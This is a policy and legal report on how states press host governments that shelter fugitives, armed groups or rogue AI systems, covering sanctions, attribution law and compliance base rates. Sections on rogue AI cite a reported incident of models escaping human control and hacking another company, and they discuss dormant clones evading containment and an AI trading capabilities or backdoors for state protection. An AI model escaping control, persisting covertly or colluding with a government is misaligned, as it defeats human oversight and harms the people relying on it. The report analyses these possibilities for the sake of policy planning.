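# Demands, sanctions and force against states that shelter dangerous non-state actors

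## Host states, sheltered actors and the tools of coercion

Governments often face a dangerous person or group based in another country. They cannot send their own police there, and a small organisation that hides among civilians is hard to fight from a distance. So they press the host government, which has police, soldiers and courts on the spot. For example, the United States demanded that the Taliban, which then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Britain and the United States pressed Libya over the bombing of an airliner above the Scottish town of Lockerbie, and several governments have pressed Pakistan over militant groups on its soil.

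The same problem could arise with software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped human control and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). If a government refused to switch off a system like that in its data centres, other governments would have to decide what to demand and how to back up the demand. That situation is still hypothetical, and the evidence on what works comes from cases involving fugitives and armed groups.

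In this report, the host state is the state where the dangerous actor lives or operates. The sheltered actor is the person, group or AI system that the host protects or tolerates. The coercing state makes the demand and threatens or applies the penalties. A safe haven is territory where a sheltered actor can live, train or plan without serious interference.

### Sponsors, tolerant hosts and weak hosts

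Host states differ in how much they want the sheltered actor there. Some sponsor it with weapons, training or money. Others give it little or no support but leave it alone. Still others want it gone but are too weak to remove it.

Toleration is the hardest of these to deal with because it is easy to deny. The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman described the pattern during the US "war on terrorism" in Brookings' *The changing nature of state sponsorship of terrorism*. Many governments neither arm nor train a group but let it act with relative impunity, and can then plead ignorance or incapacity. For example, terrorist cells operated in both Yemen and Jordan. Yemen's government chose not to act while Jordan's fought them fiercely, but Byman argued that an outsider could struggle to tell the difference. Many of the tolerant hosts were also US allies, and some gave the United States intermittent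 help while quietly letting terrorists work from their territory.

Byman (2022) argues in *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism* that the US government's list of state sponsors is dated, politicised and of little use for identifying which states actually sponsor terrorism and how aggressively. He proposes replacing it with several lists, each based on a different criterion, and distinguishing between forms of passive support.

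Distinguishing unwilling hosts from weak ones matters because penalties are meant to change a government's willingness to act. If the government is willing but too weak, a penalty weakens it further. A host government may also be divided. For example, its intelligence service may sponsor a group whose members the finance ministry would like to see in prison.

### Five demands

A coercing state can demand that the host surrender the actor to a foreign court or government, expel it, restrain it (let it stay but stop its attacks), close its facilities, such as camps, offices and bank accounts, or admit inspectors to check compliance. States often combine these demands.

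The demands differ in what the host gives up and in what outsiders can see. Surrender happens publicly on a particular day and cannot be reversed, so it is easy to verify but very hard for a government that has promised the group protection. Restraint is easiest for the host at first, but the host must keep it up indefinitely, and a quiet year may mean either that the police are doing their job or that the group is waiting. Satellites can show that a camp has emptied, though not that it will stay empty. Expulsion moves the problem elsewhere, perhaps to a worse place. Inspectors can check whether the host is keeping its other promises, but a proud government may object to foreign inspectors more than to losing the group.

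George and Simons (1994), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, offer a second way to rank demands, by ambition. The coercing state may want its opponent to stop an action short of its goal, to undo what it has already done, or to change its own government. The more ambitious the demand, the harder it is to coerce the opponent into meeting it. Restraint is near the modest end of that scale, and surrender is further along. At the far end is a demand that the host's rulers leave office, which they have almost no reason to accept because they would lose the power they most want to keep.

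### How threats are supposed to work

The theory of coercion owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) sets out Schelling's two categories, deterrence and compellence, for military readers. Deterrence is a threat that keeps someone from starting something. Compellence is a threat that makes someone do something, or stop what they are already doing. A deterrer punishes the other side if it acts, whereas a compeller usually punishes it until it complies. Most demands on host states are compellence, because the actor is already in the country.

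Schelling distinguished both forms of coercion from brute force, with which a state takes what it wants and leaves the other side nothing to decide. Coercion works only if the host concludes that giving in is better than holding out, and Biddle stresses that the outcome therefore depends on the weaker party's choice. Strong states forget this, as the United States did in Vietnam in the 1960s. It treated its aims as limited and expected North Vietnam to see them that way too. North Vietnam did not, and eventually made victory require greater sacrifices than the Americans would accept.

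Biddle also borrows Schelling's hostage example. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with, so the power to hurt usually works best while the coercer holds it in reserve. For the same reason, assurance, a believable promise that the penalties will stop if the host complies, matters as much as the threat. A host that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to give up the actor it shelters.

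Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats and limited penalties, with or without inducements, to change a government's conduct short of full war. George, who did most to develop the idea, avoided the word "compellence" because it lumps together defensive threats, which aim to stop or reverse something the opponent has done, and offensive ones, which he called blackmail. He also thought the word implied that coercion relies on threats alone, when persuasion and compromise may play a large part. This report uses "compellence" for the threat itself and "coercive diplomacy" for the wider strategy. George allows force in that strategy only if it is "exemplary", meaning just enough to show resolve and make a larger threat believable. In his smallest example, which involved no shooting, President Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms in April 1961.

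In triadic coercion, a state uses military threats or strikes against another state to make it act against a nonstate actor that it shelters or assists. Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili named the practice, and English (2019) quotes their definition in a review of their book *Triadic Coercion*. Governments use it because they find such opponents difficult to fight directly, according to New Books Network's summary of the book. Israel has the longest record of the practice. Atzili's *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, in Political Violence at a Glance, lists Israeli pressure on Egypt and Jordan in the 1950s over Palestinian infiltration, on Syria in the 1960s over raids by the Palestinian group Fatah, and on the Palestinian Authority during the Second Intifada, the uprising of the early 2000s, over Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

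The third party makes triadic coercion harder than ordinary compellence, which depends on a single decision by the target. The host must decide to act and then succeed against an actor that may be armed, popular or well hidden. Atzili concludes that the method works only on hosts with strong regimes.

### The measures, from mild to severe

Coercing states have used roughly these steps:

1. They make a demand, first in private and then in public, sometimes with a deadline.
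2. They put the actor or the host on a terrorism list, or ask the United Nations to list the actor, which obliges every member state to freeze its assets.
3. They apply financial pressure. They cut aid, or seek to put the host on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that publicly names states with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing.
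4. They impose sanctions on the host itself, such as flight bans, arms embargoes and trade restrictions.
5. They carry out limited strikes on camps or other facilities.
6. They seize or kill the sheltered person without the host's consent.
7. They invade and remove the government.

The order is only rough. A grey listing can hurt an economy more than a narrow set of UN sanctions, and a night raid may kill fewer people than a missile strike but offend the host more. Raids and invasions are also closer to brute force than to coercion, since they do not depend on the host agreeing to anything. Inducements, such as aid, diplomatic recognition or a trial on terms the host can accept, can accompany nearly every step.

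The main cases lean towards failure and crisis. A host that quietly puts an unwelcome guest on a plane seldom becomes a case study.

| Host state | Sheltered actor | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Osama bin Laden | Expel | He left for Afghanistan in 1996 |
| Libya | Two Libyans accused of the Lockerbie bombing | Surrender for trial | Libya handed them over in 1999 for trial in the Netherlands |
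| Afghanistan under the Taliban, to 2001 | Bin Laden and al-Qaeda | Surrender; close camps | The Taliban refused; a US-led invasion followed |
| Pakistan | Masood Azhar, founder of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed | Restrain, through a UN listing | The UN listed him in 2019, after China lifted its objection |
| Pakistan | The Afghan Taliban and other militant groups | Restrain; close safe havens | Partial action; Pakistan left the FATF grey list in 2022 |
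| Pakistan | Bin Laden | None before the raid | US forces killed him in 2011 |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban, since 2021 | Al-Qaeda | Restrain, under a 2020 agreement | A US drone killed al-Qaeda's leader in Kabul in 2022 |

### When the sheltered actor is an AI system

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and of any lawful operator. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, counts any system responsible for an event in which AI operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes up a stricter test from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, under which the system is outside anyone's control and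 regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The stricter test fits a sheltered AI awkwardly, because the host may be able to cut the power in an afternoon but refuse to do so. A government that has stolen a model and runs it under its own orders is closer to committing espionage than to sheltering a rogue AI.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They represent the strength of the connections inside a neural network and largely determine what the model does, as the glossary by Bengio and colleagues explains. They are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. Compute means the specialised chips an AI system runs on and the power those chips need.

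A sheltered AI would resemble a sheltered group in the way that matters most to a coercing state, because it would be on territory that another government controls. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an entrenched system across borders would require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. Vermeer examined three technical measures that the United States might launch alone (nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system) and judged them unlikely to work reliably against a system that had spread worldwide. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which a coercing state would need the host's cooperation to carry out on foreign soil.

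The types of host carry over too. One government might put the system to work, another might know of it and look away, and a third might have no idea that it is running in a commercial data centre. Telling them apart would be urgent. In an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times and describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that defence planning has concentrated on human opponents, whether states or groups, so there is little established doctrine for such cases.

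Three differences limit how far the older cases can serve as a guide. The most obvious is that an AI can copy itself, or someone can copy it. Libya no longer had the two men once it put them on an aircraft, but a government that hands over a file of weights may still have a copy. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the pressure eases, so he wants the threat eliminated before anyone relaxes containment. This makes assurance harder, because the host wants relief as soon as it complies and the coercing state has no obvious way to know when it has.

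A person can hide in a house for years, but a large AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity to operate. Gruetzemacher groups these with robots and production facilities as "survival dependencies". He thinks a system would need all five to function at global scale, but could keep running locally with only some of them. Of the differences between sheltered people and AI systems, this one helps the coercing state most, because it gives that state physical things to monitor, withhold or demand the closure of. It helps much less against a dormant copy, which needs only storage.

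Finally, the AI may strengthen the government that shelters it, as armed groups have done on a small scale with money or fighters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a rogue AI could make its allies formidable in return for protection and resources. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives a reason why a host might accept: in a fragile state worn down by long conflict, leaders may use AI in place of the intelligence officers, coordinators and decision-makers they lack. The paper calls its whole argument about loss of control speculative, and the argument depends on such states obtaining highly capable systems. But if a government did come to rely on the AI, it might not yield to a penalty heavy enough to move one that merely tolerated it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the AI could build hidden backdoors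 into the technology it supplied, so a coercing state could warn the host of that danger as well as threaten it.

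## Establishing what the host state is responsible for

Before a coercing state makes a demand, its lawyers have to work out what the host has done wrong. The state can cut aid or recall its ambassador without a legal case, because it never owed the host either, but it needs one for stronger measures. A state that has broken international law must stop and repair the damage, and the states it injured may take countermeasures. These are non-forcible acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that takes them against a host that has broken no rule is itself breaking international law.

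The basic rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds every state. They separate two issues: whether an act belongs to the state, and whether it broke a rule. Attribution of conduct is the legal step of treating an act by a private actor as an act of a state. (Technical attribution, the tracing of a cyberattack to its source, is a different job.) A government lawyer would ask:

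1. Is the actor an organ of the host state (Article 4)?
2. Did the host instruct, direct or control the act (Article 8)?
3. Did the host later adopt the act as its own (Article 11)?
4. If none of these applies, did the host breach a duty of its own by failing to prevent the act or to deal with the people behind it?

The order matters because the stakes fall sharply at the last question, where the accusation changes from the host committing the attack to its officials failing to do their job.

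### Is the actor an organ of the state?

An organ is any official or public body, from a cabinet minister to a local police force. A host cannot escape responsibility by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as one of its organs. Blaming "rogue elements" in an intelligence service is also a weak defence, because Article 7 covers officials who disobey orders or exceed their powers while acting in an official capacity. The International Law Commission cites the *Caire* case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had used their position and the means it gave them.

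An armed group outside the official structure can also count as an organ, but only if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument, and few groups meet that test. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007). Bosnia sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which Serbia later replaced in the case. Yugoslavia had financed the Bosnian Serbs and paid some of their officers' salaries, but the International Court of Justice found that the Bosnian Serb army had real autonomy and was not an organ of Yugoslavia (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007).

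### Did the state direct or control the attack?

Most arguments about sponsors turn on Article 8, and two courts have read its key word, "control", differently.

The strict reading comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the 1980s the United States funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, and in 1986 the Court refused. It accepted that the contras depended heavily on American support, but found that they could have committed their abuses without American direction. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The Court still held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras.

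The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals, set a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against civilians. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, which in turn depended on how closely Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. In 1999 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber settled on "overall control". Under this test a state must help plan and supervise a force's military operations, as well as finance and equip the force, but it need not direct each operation. The Chamber found that Yugoslavia met this test.

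In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice kept to its own test, which required Bosnia to show that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled each operation. The evidence suggested that Bosnian Serb officers had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The Court held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide.

The International Law Commission had already pointed out that the *Tadić* tribunal was deciding a different question, about individual guilt and the laws of war. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007), who had been one of the *Tadić* judges, defended overall control as the right test for organised armed groups. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented in the Srebrenica case partly on the same ground, arguing that overall control should be enough where a state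 and a group share an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. The strict test lets a sponsor arm killers and avoid responsibility for the killings by leaving the choice of victims to them, but overall control can make a state responsible for atrocities it neither ordered nor knew about.

A claim against a sponsor will probably have to meet the strict test, because the court most likely to hear a dispute between states uses it. The choice of test makes no difference for a host that merely tolerates a group, because letting people live in a country is not planning or supervising their operations.

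### Did the state adopt the attack afterwards?

In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice, ruling in 1980, divided the crisis into two periods. At first the militants were private persons, and Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy and end the seizure. Then Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities followed his policy, which made the hostage-taking an act of Iran from then on.

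The International Law Commission interprets adoption narrowly. Governments often applaud acts they had no part in, and verbal approval alone is not adoption. The state must clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and make it its own, in words or by its behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is the capture of Adolf Eichmann, a fugitive Nazi official, in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister described the captors as a "volunteer group", but Israel held Eichmann and tried him, and the Commission thinks this may have amounted to adopting the abduction.

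### Did the state fail in its own duty?

If the attack is not attributable to the host state, the claim against that state rests on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states.

In the leading case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, with serious loss of life. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case, Judgment of April 9th, 1949* (1949) describes the minelaying as the work of "persons unknown". Britain did not have to prove who they were, but it did have to prove that Albania knew about the mines. Albania's control of the coast did not prove this by itself, but it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim can hardly collect evidence on another state's territory. As UNEP's summary of the case explains, the judges inferred from such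 evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn shipping, and it later awarded Britain £843,947. The judges also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines in November 1946 without Albania's consent.

Due diligence requires a host state to try to stop an attack, so a host can meet the duty even if the attack succeeds. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice asked whether Yugoslavia had used the means reasonably available to it. Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government, and it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once they decided to take the town, yet it did nothing. The Court held that this breached Yugoslavia's duty to prevent genocide under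 the Genocide Convention, and Bosnia did not have to prove that an effort would have succeeded. However, the Court awarded no compensation because it could not be sure that Yugoslav action would have averted the massacre.

Courts also take into account a state's limited means. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States complained that arms were crossing Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. The Court observed that if the United States, with all its resources, could not stop the traffic, Nicaragua, with far fewer resources, was even less likely to do so.

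How far the duty extends is unsettled. The 2001 articles contain no general rule on due diligence, because lawyers usually treat it as part of particular obligations, such as protecting embassies. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) proposes making it a general rule for deciding when states are responsible for private actors. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). Her first report, in 2026, acknowledges a lack of clarity, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she discussed the central question of whether there is a general duty not to harm other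 states or whether due diligence is only a standard of conduct attached to more specific duties. Until this is settled, a coercing state has a stronger case if it can point to a specific obligation.

On terrorism, Security Council resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, binds every UN member. Each state must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, prevent such people from using its territory against other states, and give them no support, "active or passive". A lawyer relying on the resolution does not have to link the host to a particular attack. A major weakness is that the resolution does not define terrorism, so a host can reply that the people it shelters are freedom fighters. The resolution also does not make their attacks acts of the host state.

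### Why sheltering is usually a separate wrong

The Srebrenica judgment also covered General Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, whom the UN tribunal had indicted for genocide. The International Court of Justice found ample information indicating that he had spent long periods in Serbia, and found that the authorities had not done what they reasonably could to find and arrest him. It held by fourteen votes to one that Serbia had broken its duty to cooperate with the tribunal and must hand him over. The court nevertheless cleared Serbia of committing the genocide itself.

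A state that shelters a group is normally responsible for its own failure to act against the group, not for the group's attacks. Giving the group a home does not make its members state officials, and it does not amount to directing their operations or adopting what they have done. Article 16 of the articles, on aiding another's wrong, covers help to another state but not to a private group. The host's own failure supports demands that it close camps and make arrests. It may also support a demand for surrender if a treaty or a Security Council decision requires one. It is a poor basis for demanding that the host pay for the whole attack. The law of self-defence determines whether it ever justifies force.

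### The Taliban, Libya and Pakistan

**The Taliban, 2001.** The United States accused the Taliban of harbouring al-Qaeda and tried to come as close as it could to saying that they had carried out the 11 September attacks. President George W. Bush told Congress that the regime was committing murder by aiding and abetting it. In a more careful letter to the Security Council on 7 October, the United States argued that the Taliban's decision to let al-Qaeda use Afghan territory as a base had made the attacks possible.

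The American case for attributing the September 11 attacks to the Taliban was weak. The United States produced no evidence that the Taliban had directed the attacks, and the Taliban publicly condemned them. The 9/11 Commission later reported evidence that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had opposed a major attack on the United States that year. The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not include harbouring as a ground of attribution, although some lawyers have defended the American position by arguing that it is a special ground.

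The case that the Taliban had failed in their own obligations was very strong. The Security Council had told them in 1998 to stop sheltering terrorists and in 1999 to hand over bin Laden, so they could not plead ignorance. Resolution 1373 added little to the case over the attacks, because it came after them and a state can breach only an obligation already in force, but it did cover the sheltering that continued afterwards. It did not help the Taliban that only three governments recognised them, because the International Law Commission treats a general de facto government as part of the state. The Commission cites the Court's view that responsibility for harm to other states is based on physical control of territory.

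**Libya, 1988 to 1992.** Libya is unusual among these cases because Britain and the United States accused its own officials, rather than a private group it tolerated. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 and killed 270 people. In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two alleged Libyan intelligence agents. If the charges were right, the bombing was Libya's own act under Article 4, and due diligence was not at issue. The two governments demanded that Libya surrender the men, accept responsibility for the actions of its officials and pay compensation.

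The theory was simple, but it required proof that these men planted the bomb and that they did so in an official capacity. Britain and the United States were asking Libya to accept responsibility before a trial had established either. Their demand that Libya surrender the suspects had a separate weakness. The Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them, and Libya offered to do that. The two governments got around this in March 1992 through a binding Security Council resolution, which took priority over the treaty.

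**Pakistan.** In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group, was a "veritable arm" of Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence agency (ISI). That is close to calling the network a state organ. The ISI is certainly a state organ, so any help it gave the network was Pakistan's own act, whoever in the agency approved it. But to attribute the network's attacks to Pakistan, the United States would have had to show that the network depended completely on Pakistan or that Pakistan controlled each operation. It never put such proof before a court, and much of the evidence was presumably secret intelligence.

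India made the more modest claim in February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir for which Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Its foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, argued that training camps of that size could not have operated without the Pakistani authorities' knowledge, and that Pakistan had promised in 2004 not to let its territory be used for terrorism against India. This is almost exactly the *Corfu Channel* argument. Its weak points are factual. Pakistan denied that the camps existed, asked for evidence it could act on, and has often pointed to its own losses in fighting militants. The dispute then becomes whether Pakistan did what it reasonably could, and an accuser usually has a stronger case with a record of specific requests that Pakistan ignored than with a general charge of bad faith.

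### Applying the rules to a rogue AI

No international court appears to have ruled on who answers for an AI system that acts outside anyone's control. Domestic law is barely further along. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* cites the law professor Gabriel Weil on the OpenAI escape of July 2026. He noted that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, the AI platform that its models attacked, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. That debate is about companies under American law, so conclusions about states rest mostly on analogy.

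**Is it a state organ?** Responsibility is easiest to establish when a government runs the system itself. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that Article 4 applies when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, even if software carried out the operation. The legal researcher Nuno Marques reaches a similar result on different grounds, arguing that a state that chooses to deploy AI is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, whether or not it intended them.

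Both arguments concern systems that a state deploys. A host that lets an escaped model keep running in a commercial data centre has not deployed it. State ownership of the data centre would not change this by itself, because the International Law Commission does not attribute a company's conduct to a state merely because the state owns the company. The host would be deploying the model if a ministry connected it to the ministry's own network and began giving it work. The host might then argue that the model had exceeded its instructions. Under Article 7, that is no excuse when an official disobeys, and by analogy it should be no excuse here. But the article was written for people and public bodies, and a model might be neither.

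No authority settles whether software can be a "person or group of persons" under Article 8. The Commission reads the phrase broadly enough to cover companies and informal groups, but these all have people behind them. Software falls outside the article on a literal reading, though a purposive reading should include it, because the article exists to stop states from acting through others while denying responsibility. A careful lawyer would avoid the question by basing the claim on the conduct of the people or firms involved, such as the officials who gave the instructions or the firm that ran the servers.

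The control test would be a problem anyway, because a host that cannot steer a rogue AI does not have effective control of it. But proof of instructions, direction or control is enough. If the host asked the AI to break into a particular network and it did so, that instruction should make the intrusion the host's own act, assuming that Article 8 covers software at all.

**Would giving the AI chips, or using its output, be adoption?** Supplying chips and electricity looks like American support for the contras. It is the host's own conduct and may well be unlawful, but it does not make the AI's attacks the host's. Using the output is harder to classify. A government that reads stolen files after the event has benefited from the theft without necessarily adopting it, but the Commission was willing to see possible adoption when Israel benefited from an abduction by supposed volunteers. The case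 for adoption would be strongest if the attack were still going on. For example, if the AI were holding a foreign power grid hostage and the host decided to keep the AI running as leverage, the parallel with Tehran would be close.

A failure of due diligence is the claim a coercing state could most often prove against a host, and it does not depend on whether software counts as a person. The coercing state has to show that the host knew about the software and had the means to act. The inference of knowledge in *Corfu Channel* might work for a large system running in a data centre, though not for a dormant copy. The coercing state can resolve this by giving formal notice, with the location and the technical evidence, because the host can then no longer say it did not know.

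Reasonable steps would probably include investigating, isolating the machines or cutting their power, preserving the logs and warning other states at risk, much as Albania should have warned ships. States have not agreed on such a list. The closest general text, the Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, requires "all appropriate measures", but it covers activities that do harm through their physical consequences, so it may not cover a purely digital attack. The host would be in breach if it made no effort, but not if a copy escaped despite a serious effort. Even if the host was in breach, a claim for compensation could fail, as Bosnia's did, because other copies might have caused the same damage anyway.

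Resolution 1373 might not be an adequate substitute. It requires states to deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, and a model that steals data or computing power may not fit that description even if "those" can include software. The Security Council would probably have to pass a new resolution that identified the system and set out what the host must do in order to put the host under a clear duty to shut it down.

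## Estimating whether the host government will comply

A host government may not comply even when the coercing state has a sound legal case. Before threatening anything, the coercing state needs to estimate whether the host's rulers would rather give up the actor than take the punishment, and whether they could deal with the actor if they tried. Governments sometimes ignore the question of ability. In August 2006, four weeks into Israel's war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps until its government took responsibility for the group. Pearlman and Atzili recount that when a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied that this was "not my business".

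### Why strong regimes comply more readily

That war prompted Pearlman and Atzili's work on triadic coercion. They examined Israel's use of it against all its neighbours from 1949 onwards, studying how Israel's military made decisions, how each host regime governed, and how each regime got on with the armed groups on its soil. Because Israel is the coercing state in every case, differences in the results probably have a lot to do with the hosts.

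Pearlman and Atzili conclude that triadic coercion can succeed only against a regime with some minimum of strength, however powerful the coercing state is. The coercing state needs an opponent that can do a difficult job, whereas in an ordinary dispute it would prefer a weak one. The regime must be cohesive enough to decide that avoiding foreign attack matters more than the group does, and it must have the police, administration and domestic authority to carry out an unpopular policy. In a 2024 interview with Stacie Goddard, Atzili listed the other conditions, which apply to deterrence generally. The coercing state must be stronger than the host, at least locally, and it must be visibly willing to carry out its threat and clear about what it wants.

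Pearlman and Atzili's best example is Egypt. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held territory, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. They argue that neither King Farouk's government nor the officers who overthrew it wanted these raids, but neither had enough control over Gaza to stop them. After the Suez War of 1956, President Nasser had a much stronger regime, and Egypt effectively sealed the Gaza border for a decade.

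More than regime strength changed in 1956. Israel had shown what its army could do, which gave Nasser more reason to avoid a fight, as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge. UN peacekeepers also patrolled the Egyptian side of the line from 1957 to 1967. But if the earlier governments already wanted a quiet border, fear alone cannot explain the improvement.

Sobelman (2022), in *Re-conceptualizing Triangular Coercion in International Relations*, instead emphasizes whether the party under pressure has leverage over the real target. Lebanon had too little leverage over Hezbollah in the 1990s, and Israel's pressure on the Lebanese government failed. Nazi Germany used Britain and France, which had plenty of leverage over Czechoslovakia, to extract the concessions it wanted in 1938. This is a useful correction, because a government that is strong in its capital can still have no leverage over a particular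 group in the mountains.

Pearlman and Atzili argue that states keep pressuring weak hosts, even when it fails, because of strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that make force seem the proper response whether or not it works. In the six years before the 2006 war, Hezbollah killed about four Israelis a year. The war killed 165, roughly as many as would have died in forty years at the earlier rate. That rate might not have lasted, but Pearlman and Atzili found no sign that anyone in the Israeli government had made the comparison.

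### Testing the theory outside the Middle East

Pearlman and Atzili also look briefly at India's pressure on Pakistan over Kashmiri militants and at Turkey's conflicts with Iraq, Syria and Iran over the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Syria, which had a strong regime, expelled the PKK's leader in 1998 after Turkey threatened war. India's pressure on Pakistan failed in 2001 and 2008. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to a weak Pakistani regime, whose intelligence agencies kept helping militants the state had banned.

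A contributor to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security, tested the theory on two more Indian cases. In the 1990s Indian operations drove two insurgent groups from north-east India into Bhutan. Bhutan ignored them at first, and its army may have been too weak to remove them. From 1999 India pressed harder, and the insurgents began to threaten Bhutan's own stability. In December 2003 Bhutan launched its first military operation in 140 years and drove them out, with logistical and medical help from India.

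The article counts this as successful coercion of a strong, cooperative regime, but the case is better evidence for helping a willing neighbour than for threatening one. India did not attack Bhutan or impose sanctions on it, although Bhutan had to consider that India might act alone. India trained the Bhutanese army and waited until the king had built political support.

The other case is Pakistan in the 1980s under the military ruler Zia-ul-Haq, when the ISI was supporting Sikh separatists in Indian Punjab. India's foreign intelligence service set up two teams for covert attacks inside Pakistan, and the heads of the two services eventually agreed that each side would stop. The article attributes the agreement to Zia's firm grip on the country. But Zia only had to end his own agency's operation, which is easier than suppressing an independent group, and India agreed to stop its attacks in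 return.

Both cases show that regime strength is hard to measure. General Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan in 2001, also had the army's support and American money. If an analyst calls his regime weak because its agencies kept helping militants, the failure to comply becomes the evidence for the weakness that is supposed to explain it, and almost no case could disprove the theory. An analyst using the theory to forecast should judge strength beforehand and on other grounds, such as whether the army has obeyed unpopular orders or whether the police have ever arrested this group's members and kept them in prison.

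### How often threats succeed

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar attempts that worked. The largest relevant collection, Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), contains 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way, and threatened force if it did not. Sechser excluded wartime threats and threats against rebel or terrorist groups. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied in full with the main substance of the demand, without the challenger having to impose it by force. By that standard, 87 threats (41.4 per cent) succeeded.

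Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's book *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003) covers a smaller group of American attempts, mostly from the 1990s, such as those in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and North Korea. It counts only attempts that included a threat of force, and Art concluded that these fail two times out of three. Norton's (2004) review of the book singles out Martha Crenshaw's chapter on terrorism, which concludes that coercive diplomacy cannot work directly on highly dedicated non-state actors but might work on states involved with them. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, gives success rates for American threats of 18, 29 and 31 per cent from different counts, the last of which is Art's.

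None of these is the compliance rate for host states. More than half of Sechser's episodes involved territory, and handing over land is a different task from finding and arresting members of an armed group. His dataset also excludes threats that relied on sanctions alone.

The cases are not a random sample either. They leave out hosts that complied quietly, which lowers the measured success rate, and threats that governments never made because they expected a refusal, which raises it. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

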